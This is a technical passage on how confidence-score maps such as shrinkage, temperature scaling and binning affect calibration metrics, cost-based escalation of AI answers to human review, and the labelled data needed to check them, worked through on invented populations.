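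With linear shrinkage around 0.5, a threshold of t on the adjusted scores is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5 + (t − 0.5)/k on the raw scores. If k = 0.6, an adjusted threshold of 0.75 is equivalent to a raw threshold of 0.917. With temperature scaling of a single confidence score, the odds of the raw threshold are the odds of the adjusted threshold raised to the power of the temperature. A threshold of 0.75 has odds of 3, so at a temperature of 2 the raw odds must be at least 9, a probability of 0.90.

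| Threshold on adjusted scores | Raw equivalent, linear with k = 0.6 | Raw equivalent, temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.667 | 0.692 |
| 0.70 | 0.833 | 0.845 |
| 0.75 | 0.917 | 0.900 |
| 0.80 | 1.000 | 0.941 |
| 0.85 | none | 0.970 |
| 0.95 | none | 0.997 |

The linear map's highest output is 0.8, so no raw score can reach a threshold of 0.85 and the system escalates every answer. Solving for the raw score needed to reach 0.85 gives 1.083, which is not a possible confidence. The system also escalates every answer under a cost-based threshold if an error costs more than five times as much as a review, because the threshold is then above 0.8. In general, the highest score that linear shrinkage around 0.5 can produce is 0.5 + k/2, so a threshold of 0.9 can be reached only if k is at least 0.8.

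Temperature scaling has no such ceiling in theory, but clipping the raw scores creates one. At a temperature of 2, scaled scores can reach a threshold of 0.95 if the software clips raw scores at 0.999, but not if it clips them at 0.99.

### The cost of escalation in population A

The next table applies a threshold of 0.75 to population A, using the maps from the previous section. An error has a loss of 4, and a perfect review has a loss of 1.

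| Map | Answers acted on | Wrong among them | Cost of errors | Cost of reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 205 | 820 | 200 | 1,020 |
| Linear, centre 0.5, k = 0.6 | 500 | 100 | 400 | 500 | 900 |
| Temperature 2 | 500 | 100 | 400 | 500 | 900 |
| Linear, centre 0.705, k = 0.6 | 800 | 205 | 820 | 200 | 1,020 |
| Linear, centre 0.5, k = 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Binning, split at 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

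With raw scores, the system costs slightly more than the 1,000 it would cost to have a person review every answer. The loss comes from the 300 answers with a raw score of 0.80, of which only 65% are right. Acting on one of them costs 0.35 × 4 = 1.4 on average, while reviewing it would cost 1. Linear shrinkage with k = 0.6 lowers their scores to 0.68, which is below the threshold, so a person reviews them and the system saves 120.

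DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju describe this effect for a constant bias. If every estimate is too high by μ, a threshold of t on the estimates works like a threshold of t − μ on the true probabilities, and they prove that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias. Population A's two upper groups are overconfident by 0.15, so for them the raw threshold of 0.75 works like an accuracy threshold of 0.60. Because the population has only three distinct scores, its expected cost rises in steps. If the middle group had been overconfident by less than 0.10, its score would have stayed below 0.75 and the bias would not have raised the expected cost.

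The same steps explain why a better-calibrated score doesn't always lead to lower-cost decisions. Shrinkage toward 0.705 lowers the ECE but leaves the middle group at 0.76 and changes no decisions. Binning reduces the ECE to zero but costs 100 more than the fixed map. Its merged upper group scores 0.744, just below the threshold, so the system escalates every answer, which is the lowest-cost decision given only those two scores.

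The fixed linear map gives the lowest total loss here for any k between about 0.56 and 0.83, but only by luck. If the raw scores had been calibrated, with 95%, 80% and 60% of the three groups right, the total loss would have been 540 from acting on 800 answers and 600 from acting on 500. The same map would have led to acting on only 500, adding 60 to the loss.

The comparison also depends on the reviewer. If the reviewer is right 85% of the time, each escalated answer adds an average loss of 1.6 instead of 1. The total loss is then 1,140 with the raw scores and 1,200 with the shrunk scores. The raw scores do better because their overconfidence happens to lower the effective threshold to 0.60, which is the right threshold for that reviewer.

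### Costs, review budgets and habit

An operator who sets the threshold from costs needs scores that can be read as probabilities, at least near the threshold. The formula 1 − c/L gives a probability of being right, and there is no particular reason to compare that with a score on another scale. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) separates ranking inputs from choosing a cutoff. A score that ranks inputs by their expected loss is enough to build an optimal rule, but the cutoff still has to be chosen. In Chow's version, the cutoff is the point where the expected loss equals the cost of declining.

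The operator can meet the requirement by changing either the scores or the threshold. In population A, a threshold of 0.90 on the raw scores gives a total cost of 900, the same as the shrinkage map with a threshold of 0.75. Elkan recommends changing the threshold for naive Bayes classifiers, simple models whose probabilities tend to be too close to 0 or 1 but usually rank cases correctly. He advises using data to find the raw threshold that corresponds to the desired probability. Either way, the operator needs marked answers to choose the correction.

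Fitting a map to outcomes after shrinking the scores usually cancels the shrinkage. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), an experiment in which people judged images of blood cells, relies on this property. If a participant shrinks every judgment toward 0.5 by the same transformation, fitting the linear-in-log-odds formula recovers that transformation and returns the same recalibrated values as it would for the unshrunk judgments. Isotonic regression also cancels any strictly increasing map, because it uses only the order of the scores. A cost-based threshold applied after the fit therefore leads to the same decisions with or without the shrinkage.

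Some operators can't put a price on review but know how many answers they can review. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) studies this case, where the limit is how fast someone can process the inputs the classifier declines. If reviewers can handle 200 of every 1,000 answers, the software escalates the 200 with the lowest scores. Franc and colleagues treat the same problem as minimizing error for a guaranteed coverage. They say they know of no earlier formal definition, though the 2019 paper credits Chow with solving a version of it in 1957.

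A strictly increasing map doesn't change which 200 answers score lowest, so this kind of policy still escalates the same ones. The score that marks the boundary does change, and the software has to recalculate it whenever the map changes. If the software applies last month's boundary, computed on raw scores, to adjusted scores, the guarantee no longer holds.

Ties also weaken the guarantee. Suppose reviewers can handle 500 answers from population A. With raw scores, they get the two lower groups, and the system acts on the other 500 answers, 100 of which are wrong. Binning the scores into two intervals ties the upper 800 answers, so the software has to choose 300 of them arbitrarily for review. The system then acts on the remaining 500, about 128 of which are wrong.

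A budget sets the number of reviews but doesn't show whether that number is sensible. With 200 reviews, the next answers in line are right 65% of the time, so one more review would prevent 0.35 errors on average. That review would be worthwhile if an error costs more than about 2.9 times as much as a review. Finding the 65% requires outcomes or calibrated scores, so an operator who wants to justify a budget needs them as much as one who starts from costs.

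Ranking by score also stops being enough when some errors cause larger losses than others. In Elkan's example of card payments, approving a fraudulent transaction costs its full amount. A sensible review queue would then start with the answers that have the highest expected loss, (1 − score) × L, where L is the loss if the answer is wrong. Suppose one answer has raw confidence 0.95 and L = 100, and another has raw confidence 0.60 and L = 20. Their expected losses are 5 and 8, so the second is reviewed first. After linear shrinkage with k = 0.6, the expected losses are 23 and 8.8, and the order reverses. In population A, the true expected losses would be 20 and 9. So even a strictly increasing map can change which answers get reviewed within a fixed budget.

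Many thresholds aren't based on costs or budgets. Most classification software defaults to 0.5. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide from the widely used Python library scikit-learn, calls this default "most likely not optimal". Developers may choose 0.8 or 0.9 because it sounds strict or because an earlier project used it. Even if nobody has considered costs, a threshold of 0.8 implies that an error costs five times as much as a review.

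A threshold set by habit is the most exposed to a change of map, because nobody has a reason to revisit it. Suppose the software handling population A acts on scores of at least 0.80, and a developer adds a map to reduce overconfidence. Without the map, the system acts on 800 answers. With temperature scaling at 2, it acts on 500, and with linear shrinkage at k = 0.6, it acts on none. The two maps give scores within about four points of each other for every answer, but temperature scaling puts the top group at 0.81 and linear shrinkage puts it at 0.77. The AUROC doesn't change, the ECE improves under both maps, and the threshold in the configuration file is still 0.80, so the usual reports wouldn't show that the system now acts on fewer answers.

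### Error, coverage and the operating point

A plot of error against coverage separates what a map can change from what it can't. To draw it, an evaluator sorts the answers by score, accepts them from the top down, and records the error rate among the accepted answers at each coverage. For population A, the error rate is 20% at 50% coverage, 25.6% at 80%, and 29.5% when the system acts on every answer. A strictly increasing map keeps the answers in the same order, so the top 500 are still the top 500 and every point on the plot stays where it is.

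A threshold selects one point on the curve, called the operating point. At a threshold of 0.75, population A has 80% coverage with the raw scores and 50% with the shrunk scores. Shrinkage cuts the error rate among accepted answers from 25.6% to 20%, but only because the system acts on fewer answers. A higher threshold on the raw scores would have produced the same improvement. To attribute a gain to the scores themselves, an evaluator has to compare systems at equal coverage.

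An operator can use the curve to find the operating point with the lowest total loss without reading any score as a probability. With L = 4 and c = 1, acting on an extra answer reduces the loss only if it adds fewer than 0.25 errors on average. The first 500 answers add 0.20 errors each, but extending coverage from 500 to 800 adds 105 errors, or 0.35 per answer, so the operator should stop at 500. The result is the same under any strictly increasing map, but the calculation requires the outcomes.

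Chow's 1970 paper shows that the error rate can be calculated from the share of inputs rejected at each threshold, without counting errors. This works in his setting because the probabilities are the true ones. An operator who tried it on population A's raw scores would calculate 500 × 0.05 + 300 × 0.20 = 85 errors among the 800 accepted answers, but there are actually 205. After shrinkage with k = 0.6, the operator would calculate 115 errors among the 500 accepted answers, which actually contain 100.

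An operator may also set a target accuracy for the accepted answers, which leads to a different operating point from a score threshold with the same number. Franc and colleagues show that the best policy for a target error rate is again a threshold on expected loss, sometimes with a random choice for answers exactly at the boundary. For a target of 75% accuracy in population A, the system would act on the whole top group and a random 250 of the 300 answers in the middle group, or 750 answers in all, at a total cost of 1,000. With the cost-based threshold of 0.75 on calibrated scores, it would act on 500 answers at a total cost of 900. The cost-based threshold accepts a group only if acting on that group is worthwhile by itself, while under the accuracy target the top group's higher accuracy can offset the middle group's lower accuracy.

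Lowering the curve itself requires scores that rank right answers above wrong ones more often. Rabanser and Papernot compare the curve with the best possible one at the same overall accuracy, where the system accepts every right answer before any wrong one. With 705 right answers out of 1,000, a perfect ordering would make no errors up to 70.5% coverage, and at 80% coverage its accuracy would be 705/800, or 88.1%. Population A's accuracy at 80% coverage is 74.4%, nearly 14 points lower. Some of this gap may be impossible to close, since Rabanser and Papernot include inherently unpredictable outcomes among its sources.

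### Two models and one threshold

The guarantees for strictly increasing maps hold when one map applies to every answer, but many systems combine answers from several models. Suppose models X and Y both have the same record as population A, but the software shrinks only Y's scores, with k = 0.6. At a shared threshold of 0.75, the system acts on 800 of X's answers and 500 of Y's. Someone who looked only at the escalation rates might conclude that X is more reliable, although the two models are equally accurate.

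A shared review budget doesn't solve the problem. If reviewers can take half of the 2,000 answers, the software acts on the 1,000 with the highest scores. These are X's answers at 0.95 and 0.80, followed by 200 of Y's at 0.77. The software therefore accepts X's middle group, which is right 65% of the time, before Y's top group, which is right 80% of the time. This produces 245 errors, compared with 200 if the software had accepted the top group from each model.

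An operator who knows both maps can treat the two models alike by setting separate thresholds, 0.917 for X and 0.75 for Y. But models can also differ in their raw scores, before anyone applies a map. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred eight models' estimates of their own accuracy from how often they escalated. The average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while the models' actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. Equal thresholds would treat such models very differently, and no formula can undo the difference because no known map produced it. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) instead uses marked answers to choose a threshold for each model family. Setting each model's threshold at the same percentile of its own scores would need no marked answers, but it would send the same share of every model's work to review, even if one model were much better than the others.

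Replacing a model with a newer version creates the same problem. The configured threshold stays fixed, but the new model's scores are on a different scale, so the share of answers sent to review changes even if the new model is exactly as accurate as the old one.

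## Why a map alone does not show calibration, and what labelled outcomes can show

Population B is a second invented set of 1,000 answers with the same raw scores as population A: 500 at 0.95, 300 at 0.80 and 200 at 0.60. It differs only in how many answers are right. In B, 475, 240 and 120 are right, so each group's accuracy equals its raw score and the raw scores are perfectly calibrated. The table shows what linear shrinkage toward 0.5 with k = 0.6 does to each population. As before, the escalation threshold is 0.75, an error costs 4 and a perfect review costs 1.

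| | A, raw | A, shrunk | B, raw | B, shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.130 | 0.026 | 0 | 0.134 |
| Brier score | 0.216 | 0.198 | 0.120 | 0.141 |
| AUROC | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Total cost | 1,020 | 900 | 540 | 600 |

The map that corrects A's scores worsens B's calibration. It lowers B's scores to 0.77, 0.68 and 0.56, which are 18, 12 and 4 points too low, with a weighted average gap of 0.134. The software receives the same scores in both cases and returns the same output. A developer who examined only the scores, the formula and the value of k would therefore have to judge the map the same way for both populations, and would be wrong about one of them.

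A cleverer map doesn't help. Suppose some map gives the top group the new score s. Its gap from the accuracy is |s − 0.80| in A and |s − 0.95| in B, and the two gaps add up to at least 0.15 whatever s is. By the same reasoning, the gaps for the other two groups add up to at least 0.15 and 0.05. Weighting by group size,

ECE in A + ECE in B ≥ 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.13

The bound also holds for maps that merge groups, because B is more accurate than A in every group, so the differences can't cancel. Any map chosen without outcomes therefore leaves an ECE of at least 0.065 in one of the two populations.

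Dey and colleagues prove a general version for squared error. If the accuracy at some score could be either d above or d below a middle value, and the available data look the same either way, every replacement score has a squared error at least d² above the best possible in one of the two cases. Neither unlabelled answers nor a separate probe that predicts whether each answer is right removes the problem.

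In their own repair method, they train a probe on labelled answers from one source, run it on unlabelled answers from another, and fit an isotonic map from the raw confidence to the probe's predictions. The predictions take the place of outcomes, which works as long as the probe's errors average out at each score. In a simulation, they compared three probes with the same overall error. Two had errors that cancelled at each score, and the maps fitted to them were almost perfect. The third was 0.08 too high everywhere, and its map kept an excess squared error of 0.0064 (0.08²), which more unlabelled answers did not reduce. Checking whether a probe's errors cancel in a new population requires outcomes from that population.

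### Whether shrinking is at least cautious

Shrinking a score is not automatically the safe choice, because a wrongly lowered score leads to an unnecessary review, and reviews have a cost. In population B, the map sends the 300 middle answers to a person. Those reviews cost 300 and prevent 60 errors worth 240, for a net loss of 60.

Shrinking can also make a system act on more answers. Applying a threshold t to the adjusted scores is equivalent to applying a threshold of centre + (t − centre)/k to the raw scores. This raw threshold is lower than t when the centre is above t. For example, shrinking B's scores toward its average accuracy of 0.835, with k = 0.35, raises the lowest score from 0.60 to 0.753. The system then acts on all 1,000 answers, 165 of them wrong, and the cost rises from 540 to 660.

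With the centre at 0.5, shrinking can raise a score past the threshold whenever the threshold is below 0.5. Suppose an error costs 4 and a review costs 3, so the threshold is 0.25. The map with k = 0.6 turns a raw score of 0.10 into 0.26, and the system acts on an answer it would otherwise have escalated. If the raw score was accurate, acting costs 3.6 on average, compared with 3 for a review.

Some systems are underconfident. The image classifier in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* was about 94% accurate at recognizing cancerous white blood cells, but its probabilities were much less certain than that because the researchers had trained it on people's probability judgments. The calibration term of its Brier score was 0.036, about twice the 0.0185 of population A, which was overconfident. Correcting the classifier meant moving its probabilities further apart, so shrinking them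 would have made its calibration worse.

### The part of the error that a map can change

Dey and colleagues split the Brier score of an adjusted score into three parts. Let p be an answer's raw confidence, τ(p) the score after the map, and q(p) the share of answers at p that are right. Let m be the best possible estimate of an answer's chance of being right, given everything that could be used to judge it, such as the question, the wording of the answer or the model's internal activations. Then, averaging over the population,

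Brier score = average of m(1 − m) + average of (m − q(p))² + average of (τ(p) − q(p))²

The first term is outcome noise, the uncertainty that would remain even with all the available information. The second, which statisticians call grouping loss, is information missing from the score, since answers with the same raw confidence can have very different chances of being right. The third is mapping error, the gap between the adjusted score and the accuracy of answers with the same raw score.

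The formula follows from splitting the error Y − τ(p), where Y is the outcome (1 or 0), into (Y − m) + (m − q(p)) + (q(p) − τ(p)). When this sum is squared, the cross-products average to zero, because Y − m averages zero once all the information is fixed and m − q(p) averages zero among answers with the same raw score. Only the squares remain, and only the last one contains τ, so a map can change only the mapping error.

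For raw scores, the mapping error equals the calibration term, which is 0.0185 in population A and 0 in B. The other two terms, noise and hidden information, add up to 0.1978 in A and 0.1198 in B. We can't work out how each sum divides between them from scores and outcomes alone, because the split depends on what else someone could learn about the answers.

Suppose the system that confuses minutes with hours originally gives every answer a confidence of 0.9, and 80% of its answers are right. Its Brier score is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.17. Mapping 0.9 to 0.8 makes the scores perfectly calibrated and lowers the Brier score to 0.16. If every error is on a time conversion and every time conversion is an error, the remaining 0.16 comes entirely from hidden information, and a scorer that used the question could reduce it to zero. If the same number of errors occurred at random, the 0.16 would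 all be noise, and no scorer could do better.

The difference matters for escalation. With a threshold of 0.75, the system acts on every answer, because every answer scores 0.8. It makes 200 errors in 1,000 answers, for a total loss of 800. A rule that sent time conversions to a person would reduce the loss to 200. No map of the confidence score could produce that rule, because a map treats answers with the same score alike.

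Dey and colleagues found a real failure of this kind while auditing repaired scores. They isolated a group of 510 test answers from one Qwen model. The group's raw confidence averaged 0.916, but only six answers were right. Nearly all were about 1,024 tokens long, the maximum the software allowed. The researchers inspected 20 of the long answers, and all had been cut off before a final result. Checking for answers of exactly 1,024 tokens picks out almost the same group without labels. But the researchers needed labels to discover the group, including 572 for the audit itself.

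Requiring a map to preserve the order of the scores can add a further loss. Take three equally common raw scores, 0, 0.5 and 1, whose accuracies are 0, 1 and 0.5. An unrestricted map could assign each score its own accuracy. An order-preserving map can't put the middle score above the top one, so it does best by giving both 0.75. Its Brier score is then 1/24, or about 0.04, higher than the unrestricted map's. The new scores are still calibrated, since three-quarters of the answers at 0.75 are right, so checking their calibration would not reveal the loss.

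### Calibrated scores with no information

Scores can be perfectly calibrated however much information about the cases they leave out. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, show that scores are perfectly calibrated exactly when they can be produced by sorting the cases into groups, by any rule, and giving each case the accuracy of its group. If the rule uses every available detail, the scores are the best possible. At the other extreme, if the rule puts all the cases in one group, every case gets the overall accuracy as its score, and the scores are still perfectly calibrated.

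For population A, the constant is 0.705, which gives an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. This is below the threshold of 0.75, so the system escalates every answer, at a cost of 1,000. For B, the constant is 0.835, so the system acts on every answer, at a cost of 660 instead of the 540 it would get from the raw scores. Martin-Maroto and colleagues use the same kind of constant score to argue that scores can have an ECE of zero and carry no information about which answers are right.

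Full shrinkage toward the average accuracy produces this constant score, so a developer who compared maps by ECE alone could prefer the one that removes all differences between the answers' scores. The comparison should also include AUROC or the Brier score or, better, the loss from the resulting decisions.

### Separate labels for fitting and testing

Outcomes can settle which population a system resembles, but outcomes used to choose the map can't also test it. Histogram binning sets the new score in each interval to the observed accuracy of the marked answers there, so the ECE on those answers is zero by construction. If an interval has true accuracy q and n marked answers, the expected Brier score is q(1 − q)(1 − 1/n) on those answers and q(1 − q)(1 + 1/n) on new ones. With q = 0.8 and n = 10, these are 0.144 and 0.176, while using the true accuracy as the score would give 0.16. Testing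 the map on the answers used to fit it therefore makes it look better than the true accuracy, although it does worse on new answers.

A map tends to look better calibrated on the answers used to fit it than on new ones. This gap is smaller for maps with fewer constants, though with few labels those constants can still vary widely from one sample to the next. Choosing among maps has a similar effect. If a developer tries ten values of k and reports the lowest ECE, part of the improvement comes from picking the value that happened to suit the answers used for the comparison.

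Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, divided 50,000 labelled photographs from ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, into three sets. They used 20,000 to fit a Platt map, 5,000 to choose the bins, and 25,000 to measure the error. Dey and colleagues also use separate labels to fit a repair, compare it with the original score, and audit the remaining error. Few operators have so many labels, but even in a small sample, the labels used for testing should be separate from those used for fitting. The test labels also have to come from the population where the system will use the scores.

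### How much a count of right answers establishes

Suppose that 50 held-out answers have an adjusted score of 0.9 and 45 of them are right. The match is exact, but many other accuracies could easily have produced the same count. The Wilson interval collects them. For an observed share r among n answers, the 95% interval contains every accuracy q for which

|r − q| ≤ 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n)

For 45 right out of 50, the interval runs from 0.79 to 0.96. The next table shows how it narrows as the sample grows and the observed share stays at 90%. The last column applies the cost rule to the lower end of the interval.

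| Marked answers | Right | 95% interval | Acting is worthwhile across the interval if an error costs at most about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.60–0.98 | 2.5 reviews |
| 50 | 45 | 0.79–0.96 | 4.7 reviews |
| 200 | 180 | 0.85–0.93 | 6.7 reviews |
| 1,000 | 900 | 0.88–0.92 | 8.3 reviews |

If the operator knew that the accuracy was exactly 0.9, acting would be worthwhile up to a cost ratio of 10. With only 50 labels, 45 right answers support acting at a threshold of 0.75 but not at 0.80, so they may be enough for one operator and too few for another.

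The number of labels needed depends mainly on how far the accuracy is from the threshold. If the observed share is a distance d from a threshold t, the interval excludes t once

n > 3.84 × t(1 − t)/d²

Whether the map helps or harms depends on the middle group, the only one that the map moves across the threshold of 0.75. In population A, this group's accuracy is 0.65, ten points below the threshold, and 73 labels are enough to distinguish the two if the sample accuracy is exactly 65%. In population B, its accuracy is 0.80, five points above the threshold, and 289 labels are needed if the sample accuracy is exactly 80%. An operator who wants an 80% chance of a clear result needs about twice as many labels, roughly 160 for A and 560 for B.

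These formulas assume that the labels are independent. Several answers to the same question often share a mistake, so ten answers to each of five questions give less information than one answer to each of 50 questions. Dey and colleagues therefore average the errors within each question and count questions rather than answers. The labels can also be wrong, particularly when another language model assigns them, and no interval accounts for that unless someone checks a sample of the labels.

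Finding information that a score leaves out also requires labels, and a test based on scores alone will miss it. Dey and colleagues simulated answers with calibrated scores of 0.35 or 0.65. Each score covered two equally common subgroups, one 5 points more accurate than the score and the other 5 points less. A test that compared errors across subgroups detected the problem in 13% of runs with 100 labelled questions, 44% with 500 and 98% with 2,000. A test that used only the scores raised an alarm in about 5% of runs at every size, which is its false-alarm rate. The researchers also tested 30 sets of repaired scores from real language models. Tests that rely on large-sample approximations found errors related to features of the answers in all 30 sets and errors visible from the score in seven. More conservative tests that don't use those approximations found neither kind of error in any set.

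### Why a measured calibration error can be too high or too low

An estimate of ECE has two biases that pull in opposite directions.

Chance makes the estimated ECE too high. In a finite sample, each group's measured accuracy differs a little from its true accuracy, and ECE counts every difference as a positive gap, so the differences don't cancel. Population B has an ECE of exactly zero, but if it described a long stream of answers, the measured ECE of random samples from that stream would average about 0.015 with 1,000 answers and about 0.05 with 100. A measured ECE of 0.05 on 100 answers is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration. Kumar and colleagues recommend an estimator from weather forecasting that squares the gaps and subtracts the amount expected from chance. They prove that the number of labels it needs grows with the square root of the number of bins, while the number the ordinary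 estimator needs grows in proportion to the number of bins.

Binning makes the estimate too low when opposite errors cancel within a bin. Shrinkage makes this especially likely because it pushes scores into the same bin. Population B's original scores are perfectly calibrated, and shrinking them toward 0.835 with k = 0.1 changes them to 0.847, 0.832 and 0.812. The usual ten bins of equal width put all 1,000 answers in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9, where the average score and the accuracy are both 0.835, so the measured ECE is still zero. Grouping the answers by their exact shrunk score instead gives errors of 10, 3 and 21 percentage points for the three groups, and an ECE of about 0.10.

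Kumar and colleagues prove that, apart from sampling noise, binning can never overstate the calibration error and can understate it by almost any amount. For any fixed set of bins and any continuous range of scores, they construct a population with a binned error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49, measured as the square root of the average squared gap. Half the scores in each bin are much too high and half are much too low, so the errors cancel. Real systems are unlikely to be this extreme, but binning can understate their error too. On the ImageNet photographs, after Platt scaling, 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, and finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as large.

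Using more bins reduces this bias but leaves fewer labels in each bin, which increases the bias from chance. An evaluator can at least report the error for several bin counts, because a result that holds for only one of them is weak evidence.

### Guarantees that assume nothing about the population

Gupta and colleagues prove that no method of fitting maps can guarantee calibration for every population if its output can take every value in some interval. To meet their guarantee, a method given n labelled answers must produce scores within ε of the accuracy at that score, with probability at least 1 − α, whatever the population and the original scores. As n grows, ε must shrink to zero. The output therefore has to be limited to values that could be numbered in a list. Platt scaling and temperature scaling fail this requirement, while histogram binning can meet it.

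This is because every answer on a continuous scale can have a different score, which leaves at most one outcome per score, however many labels the developer collects. A population in which every answer has an even chance of being right can then produce data that look like those from a population in which each score has a fixed outcome, with right and wrong scores interleaved too finely for any sample to reveal the pattern. At any given score, a range of plausible accuracies that is valid for both populations must include 0.5 for the first and 0 or 1 for the second, so it stays wide even with unlimited data.

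The theorem shows that trusting Platt-scaled scores requires an assumption, not that the scores are bad. The assumption is usually that accuracy changes smoothly with confidence. This is often reasonable, and a developer with 200 labels may do better with it than without it. The theorem matters less for models that state their confidence as a whole percentage, because an evaluator with enough answers can measure the accuracy at each of the 101 possible values.

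Avoiding the assumption takes many more labels. Suppose a developer uses histogram binning with ten bins and wants to be 95% sure that every bin's measured accuracy is within 5 percentage points of its true accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that holds for any population, guarantees this with about 1,200 labels in each bin, or 12,000 in all. According to Kumar and colleagues, histogram binning needs a number of labels proportional to B/ε² to reach a calibration error of ε with B bins, whereas fitting a suitable formula needs a number proportional to 1/ε².

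The scaling-binning calibrator is a compromise between fitting a formula and binning. The developer fits a formula such as Platt scaling on one set of answers, then uses a second set to choose bins that hold equal numbers of answers. Each fitted score is replaced with the average fitted score in its bin, computed on a third set. The fitted scores within a bin vary much less than the outcomes, which are all 0 or 1, so their average is more stable than the average outcome. The final scores take only B values, one for each bin, so their calibration error can be measured. With 100 bins, the method had a 35% lower calibration error than histogram binning on one set of images and about one-fifth the error on ImageNet. It needs a number of labels proportional to 1/ε² + B, and it still depends on the formula being roughly right.

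### A betting test for adopting a map

An operator who already has a working confidence score may only need to know whether a proposed replacement has a lower Brier score, not the current score's exact calibration error. Dey and colleagues test this using an imaginary bet.

For each labelled answer, let D be the squared error of the new score minus that of the old one, so a negative D favors the new score. If the new score never differs from the old by more than δ, then D always lies between −b and b, where b = δ(2 − δ). The bettor starts with a stake of 1, chooses a fraction s between 0 and 1, and after each answer multiplies the stake by

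1 − s × D/b

The stake grows when the new score does better and shrinks when it does worse. If the new score is no better on average, each factor has an average of at most 1, so the expected stake never exceeds 1. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the stake reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. An operator who adopts the new score only if the stake reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of adopting one that isn't an improvement. With H candidates to choose from, the stake has to reach 20H to keep that 5% limit. The researchers average the stakes for five values of s because the best value isn't known in advance. They also average D over the answers to each question.

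For example, the shrinkage map with k = 0.6 changes no score by more than 0.2, so b = 0.36. With s = 0.5, a right answer in the top group multiplies the stake by 0.93, because shrinking moved its confidence score away from the outcome, and a wrong one multiplies it by 1.43. In population A, where 80% of the top group is right, the gains outweigh the losses. Over all three groups, the stake grows by about 1.3% per answer and typically reaches 20 after about 240 answers. In population B, which has the same map and scores but different outcomes, the stake falls by about 3.4% per answer.

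Dey and colleagues compared betting with a more familiar test, which takes the average of D, adds a safety margin based on its variance and range, and adopts the candidate only if the result is below zero. They replayed 47,400 ways of dividing existing labelled data, with 16 candidates each time. Betting adopted a candidate that lowered the error in 42.95% of the divisions, compared with 15.09% for the other test. Neither test adopted a candidate that turned out worse on a separate set of answers. With 250 labelled questions for the comparison, the rates were 67% and 17%. The divisions reuse data from only 30 collections of scores, so they are far from 47,400 independent trials, but the gap is large.

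However, the results give little support for maps. More than 99% of the candidates that the betting test adopted were predictors that used further information about the answers, such as the model's internal activations. Maps of the original score often passed the test, but a richer predictor nearly always did better. When the starting score had already been recalibrated, the test kept it every time. The possible gains from another map were below 0.001, and each comparison had at most 100 labels.

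Even large errors take many labels to confirm. In a simulation where every score was 16 points too high, the betting test required 1,000 labelled questions before it reliably adopted a better score, and the other test required 2,000, the largest number tested. Comparing scores by their agreement with a probe requires no labels, but it can favor the worse score. In another simulation, a biased probe ranked two scores in the wrong order, and a correction based on labelled answers fixed the ranking.

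Passing the test shows that the new score has a lower squared error, but the score may still be badly calibrated and may lead to worse decisions. Shrinking population A's scores toward 0.78 with k = 0.15 lowers the Brier score from 0.216 to 0.211, so with enough labels the map would pass the test and be adopted. But the map raises scores of 0.60 to 0.753, just above the threshold of 0.75. The system then acts on all 1,000 answers, and the cost rises from 1,020 to 1,180.

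### A check centred on the threshold

An operator who wants to know whether a map improves escalation can concentrate the labels on the answers that it affects.

1. Decide on the population, the grading rule and the costs, and fix the map and the threshold before looking at any of the labels set aside for the test.

2. Convert the adjusted threshold to a raw one and find the answers that would be treated differently. With k = 0.6, a centre of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.75, these are the answers with raw scores from 0.75 up to 0.917. In populations A and B, they are the middle group.

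3. Mark a random sample of those answers, from as many different questions as possible. Everyday review records are not enough, because reviewers see only the answers that the system escalates. The ones it acts on have no labels unless someone samples them on purpose.

4. Calculate the Wilson interval for the share that is right and compare it with the cost-based threshold. If the whole interval is below the threshold, sending these answers to review lowers the cost. If the whole interval is above, it raises the cost. With all 300 middle answers marked, the interval is 0.59 to 0.70 for A and 0.751 to 0.841 for B, so the map should be used for A and rejected for B, though for B only just.

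5. If the interval includes the threshold, mark more answers, up to a total chosen in advance. Stopping as soon as the interval clears the threshold makes a false result more likely than 5%. It may also be sensible to stop and accept the uncertainty, because a wrong choice costs little when the accuracy is close to the threshold. For a group d away from it, the loss is d times the cost of an error for each answer. In B, that is 0.05 × 4 × 300 = 60.

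6. Mark a second sample from the answers that the system will still act on, and compare their accuracy across a few features chosen in advance, such as the type of question, the length of the answer and whether the answer is complete. If one kind of answer falls well below the threshold, escalate it by a separate rule, since no map of the confidence score can single it out.

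## Simulation studies of shrinkage estimated from small samples

A developer can use marked answers to choose how strongly to shrink, but a small sample may give a badly wrong value. Medical statisticians know this problem well, because models that predict a patient's risk of death or illness are often fitted to a few hundred records. They study it with simulations in which they set the true probabilities, generate hundreds of samples, fit a model to each, and check each model on thousands of new cases. This shows how much shrinkage each model needed, which a developer with a single real sample never finds out.

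### Shrinking a clinical model's coefficients

A clinical prediction model is often a logistic regression:

log-odds of the event = α + β₁x₁ + … + β_Q x_Q

The x's are Q predictors, such as age or blood pressure, and the statistician estimates the coefficients β from past patients. With few patients and many predictors, the model also fits chance patterns in the sample, which is called overfitting. The coefficients then tend to be too far from zero, so the model predicts risks that are too close to 0 or 1.

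The simplest correction multiplies every coefficient by the same factor S, usually between 0 and 1, and refits the intercept so that the average predicted risk matches the share of patients who had the event:

new log-odds = α* + S(β₁x₁ + … + β_Q x_Q)

The sum in brackets is the old log-odds minus α, so the new log-odds equal S times the old ones plus a constant, which is Platt scaling with slope S. Shrinking the coefficients uniformly therefore applies a shrinkage map to the predicted risks and leaves their AUROC unchanged.

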